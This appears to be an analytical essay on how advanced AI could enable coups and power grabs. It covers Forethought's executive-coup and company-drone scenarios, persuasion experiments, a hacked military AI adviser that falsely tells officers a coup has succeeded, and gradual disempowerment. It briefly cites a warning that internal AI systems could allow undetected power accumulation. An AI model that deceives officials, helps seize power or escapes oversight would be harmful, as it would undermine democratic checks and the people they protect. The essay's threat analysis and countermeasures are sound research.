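In Forethought's scenario for an executive coup, which involves no robot soldiers, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps exclusive access to its best systems. His party wins landslides with AI-designed messages. He spies on the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. He then launches a cyberattack that is blamed on a foreign power, uses it to claim emergency powers, and finally dissolves the legislature.

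Many routes to power need only software. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. For example, 1,000 investigators who each work 1,600 hours a year can handle 8,000 cases if each case takes 200 hours. If AI did all but ten hours of the work on each case, they could handle 160,000, and a president could have them look for offences by every prominent opponent. AI could also replace officials who might refuse an improper instruction or leak it. Forethought is especially concerned about this happening in electoral commissions and other bodies that exist to check the executive.

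The objector can reply that backsliding is slow too. AI can't speed up the timetables for elections and court vacancies, and prosecutions still need judges. Davidson's examples took many years. He told 80,000 Hours that Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power, and that it lost nearly all its checks and balances over the next 10 or 20 years. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán pressured the media and changed the electoral system, and Davidson said in 2025 that people no longer really considered the country a democracy.

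Events since then show how much the last step matters. Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power, and conceded. Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, lost the 2024 election according to tallies published by the opposition, but the army's leaders stood by him and he stayed in office until American forces removed him in January 2026. Soldiers also determined whether Chávez stayed in power in 2002, when officers detained him for two days before loyal troops brought him back.

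Premise (1) holds up well, because an executive coup still needs at least the army's acquiescence. But acquiescence is much easier to get than help. Plotters outside government have to persuade troops to act, but when a president ignores a court, the president's opponents are the ones who need someone to act. An officer who marched on an elected president without lawful orders would also be attempting a coup. Inaction by soldiers could therefore be enough for a long time.

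Military inaction is not enough if the president needs troops to clear a large protest. Davidson noted on AXRP that the military had resisted when President Trump wanted its help to deter protests. Inaction also won't keep an American president in power after a fixed term ends, because soldiers who follow the chain of command will then obey the successor. A president who wanted to stay would have to control the election or its count beforehand, and AI might help with that.

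### What the persuasion experiments measured

The landslides in this scenario require AI to change a great many people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

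Compared with that group, professional canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, who had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation, raised it by 8.3 points. AI raised it by about 13 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

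AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

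*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a covert campaign. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

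Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. If votes shifted as much as opinions on this policy, the one-point shift would change the margin between two candidates by two points, which could decide only a close election. The open conversation had a much larger effect, but as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out, a chatbot can't force anybody to have one.

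Other writers also doubt that success in experiments carries over to politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no real-world evidence that it does, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the milder claim that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. This is good evidence against today's models producing landslides, but weaker evidence about exclusive access, where a president has much better AI than the opposition and may also control some of the media.

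A leader would also need to know which allies to buy off and when to defy a court. Davidson said on AXRP that he expects AI to become good at this kind of strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because there is no quick, automatic way to check during training whether a political plan worked.

Neither experiment tested soldiers, judges or legislators, or put anyone's career or life at risk. The experiments measured opinions and small donations, whereas soldiers in a coup act largely on what they expect other soldiers to do. So someone who couldn't persuade an officer to approve of a coup might still convince the officer that it had already succeeded.

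### An AI adviser that says the coup has succeeded

In Forethought's scenario of a military coup with human soldiers, the army has come to rely on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply it, but most personnel use the most capable system. A few officers with access to advanced cyber tools hack that system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and can't be stopped. The plotters then seize the main government buildings, and nobody in the army seriously resists.

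The adviser serves the same purpose as the captured radio station in Singh's account of coups, because every officer knows that the others are hearing from it too. It may work better than the radio because it can also answer each officer's questions.

It doesn't have to persuade anyone to join. Suppose a loyal officer gains $r$ by resisting when enough others also resist, and loses $k$ by resisting when they don't. If $q$ is the probability that enough others will resist, then resisting is worthwhile only when

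$$q > \frac{k}{r+k}$$

If $k$ is four times $r$, the officer will resist only if more than 80% sure that the others will too. A message that lowers the officer's confidence from 95% to 70% is enough to prevent resistance. It could work even on officers who suspect that the message is false, since they don't know how many others believed it.

An obvious response is to phone a colleague. Davidson argues that soldiers often don't compare views because it is dangerous to be known as an opponent of a regime that may already have won. That fear is probably weaker in an established democracy, where an officer can ask whether a message is genuine without taking a side. The officer also has good reason to ask. If they thought a hacked adviser was ten times as likely as a real change of loyalty across the army, and either would produce the same message, a hack is still ten times as likely after the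 message arrives.

Officers have to check quickly, because a coup can be over within hours. They also need a channel that the plotters don't control, and Forethought suggests that the plotters might hack military communications as well. An army could prepare by keeping a separate phone network and a second AI adviser from another company, and by requiring officers to confirm any change of government with a superior they know. The Pentagon already offers its staff models from several companies, but that helps only if officers consult more than one.

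The plotters still need some willing soldiers to seize key buildings, and recruiting even those few would be risky in a mature democracy. But the rest of the army only has to hesitate. This route could become possible as soon as officers trust AI advice enough to act on it, which may be years before robots can replace soldiers.

### A company that builds its own force

A group that secretly builds its own military force does not need the army. In Forethought's example, an AI company replaces its staff with AI, takes in trillions of dollars, and builds general-purpose robots and a vast network of factories. The government, worried about the company's monopoly power, moves to break it up. The chief executive responds by having the robots make tiny drones, which "neutralise" key officials and patrol the capital.

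Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried to take power with its own weapons. The weapons needed soldiers, who were committed to the law, and several manufacturers would have had to work together. A company with a near monopoly on the best AI, and robots to do the fighting, might face neither obstacle.

The company wouldn't need Congress to fund its force or the army to test it, so it would avoid some of the slowest steps in military automation. But it would still need factories, materials and time to make the drones work, so some of the lag would remain, depending on what the factories already make. A robot-run factory that already makes delivery drones might switch to armed ones much faster than a car plant can change products. Most of the build-up would then look like ordinary business growth, leaving little time to react once the company began making weapons.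 Forethought therefore wants governments to oversee factories based on what they could produce, whatever their intended purpose.

The AI would be easier to hide than the factories. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, where rapid self-improvement could lead to "undetected power accumulation". Outsiders might therefore see the factories without knowing how good the weapons designs were. The paper recommends that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, which would make such a surprise less likely.

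Davidson concedes most to the objector on this kind of plan. Filan asked him on AXRP whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access but without loyal AI throughout the army and government. "I think it's a lot less clear," Davidson said. He thought the obvious use of that access would be to get advice on putting loyal AI into those institutions, which would mean waiting for them to automate. Otherwise, the leader might set up automated factories, perhaps as part of a military research project, and quickly make nanobots or "amazing drones". Davidson said this depended on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI.

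An AI company would get exclusive access to advanced AI more easily than a president would, since it has its own best models by default. But it would have a much weaker claim to rule. A drone attack on the government would show everyone that a coup was happening, which a president can avoid by ignoring one check at a time. Soldiers would have little doubt about which side was lawful, so the drones would have to defeat an army that was willing to fight, or frighten it into giving up.

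The closest example Filan could think of was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who sent his men towards Moscow in 2023 and then gave up. He already had an experienced private army, so something other than a lack of fighters stopped him.

### Losing the check without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that automation could weaken the check in premise (2) without anyone plotting a coup. Relying on human soldiers, police and intelligence officers restrains governments, because these people can refuse particular orders. They may also overthrow a government that treats them or their communities too badly, or stand by while others do so.

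Automating their work weakens both restraints, and governments have ordinary reasons to do it. AI could make security forces cheaper and reduce crime, and a country that relied on people might fall behind its rivals. Relying on taxes from AI companies could also make governments less attentive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded this way to one funded by oil, and Forethought makes the same comparison when it explains why AI could encourage backsliding.

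A long automation lag helps less against this danger than against a coup. Premise (4) relies on people seeing a threat and organising against it, but here each step may be legal and even popular. Opponents would have to resist a general trend, with no plotter to blame. The objector can fairly reply that this isn't a coup and doesn't show that a small group could seize power by surprise. But it would make a later executive coup easier, because a president who needed the army to stand aside would need fewer people to acquiesce.

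Rulers might still need the consent of the population. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, suggests that states, however unpopular, may become able to produce weapons, and that robots may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. One commenter replies that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel the people living there. Another commenter sees that willingness as the crux. A ruler with obedient robots could act on it alone, without needing many human soldiers to share it.
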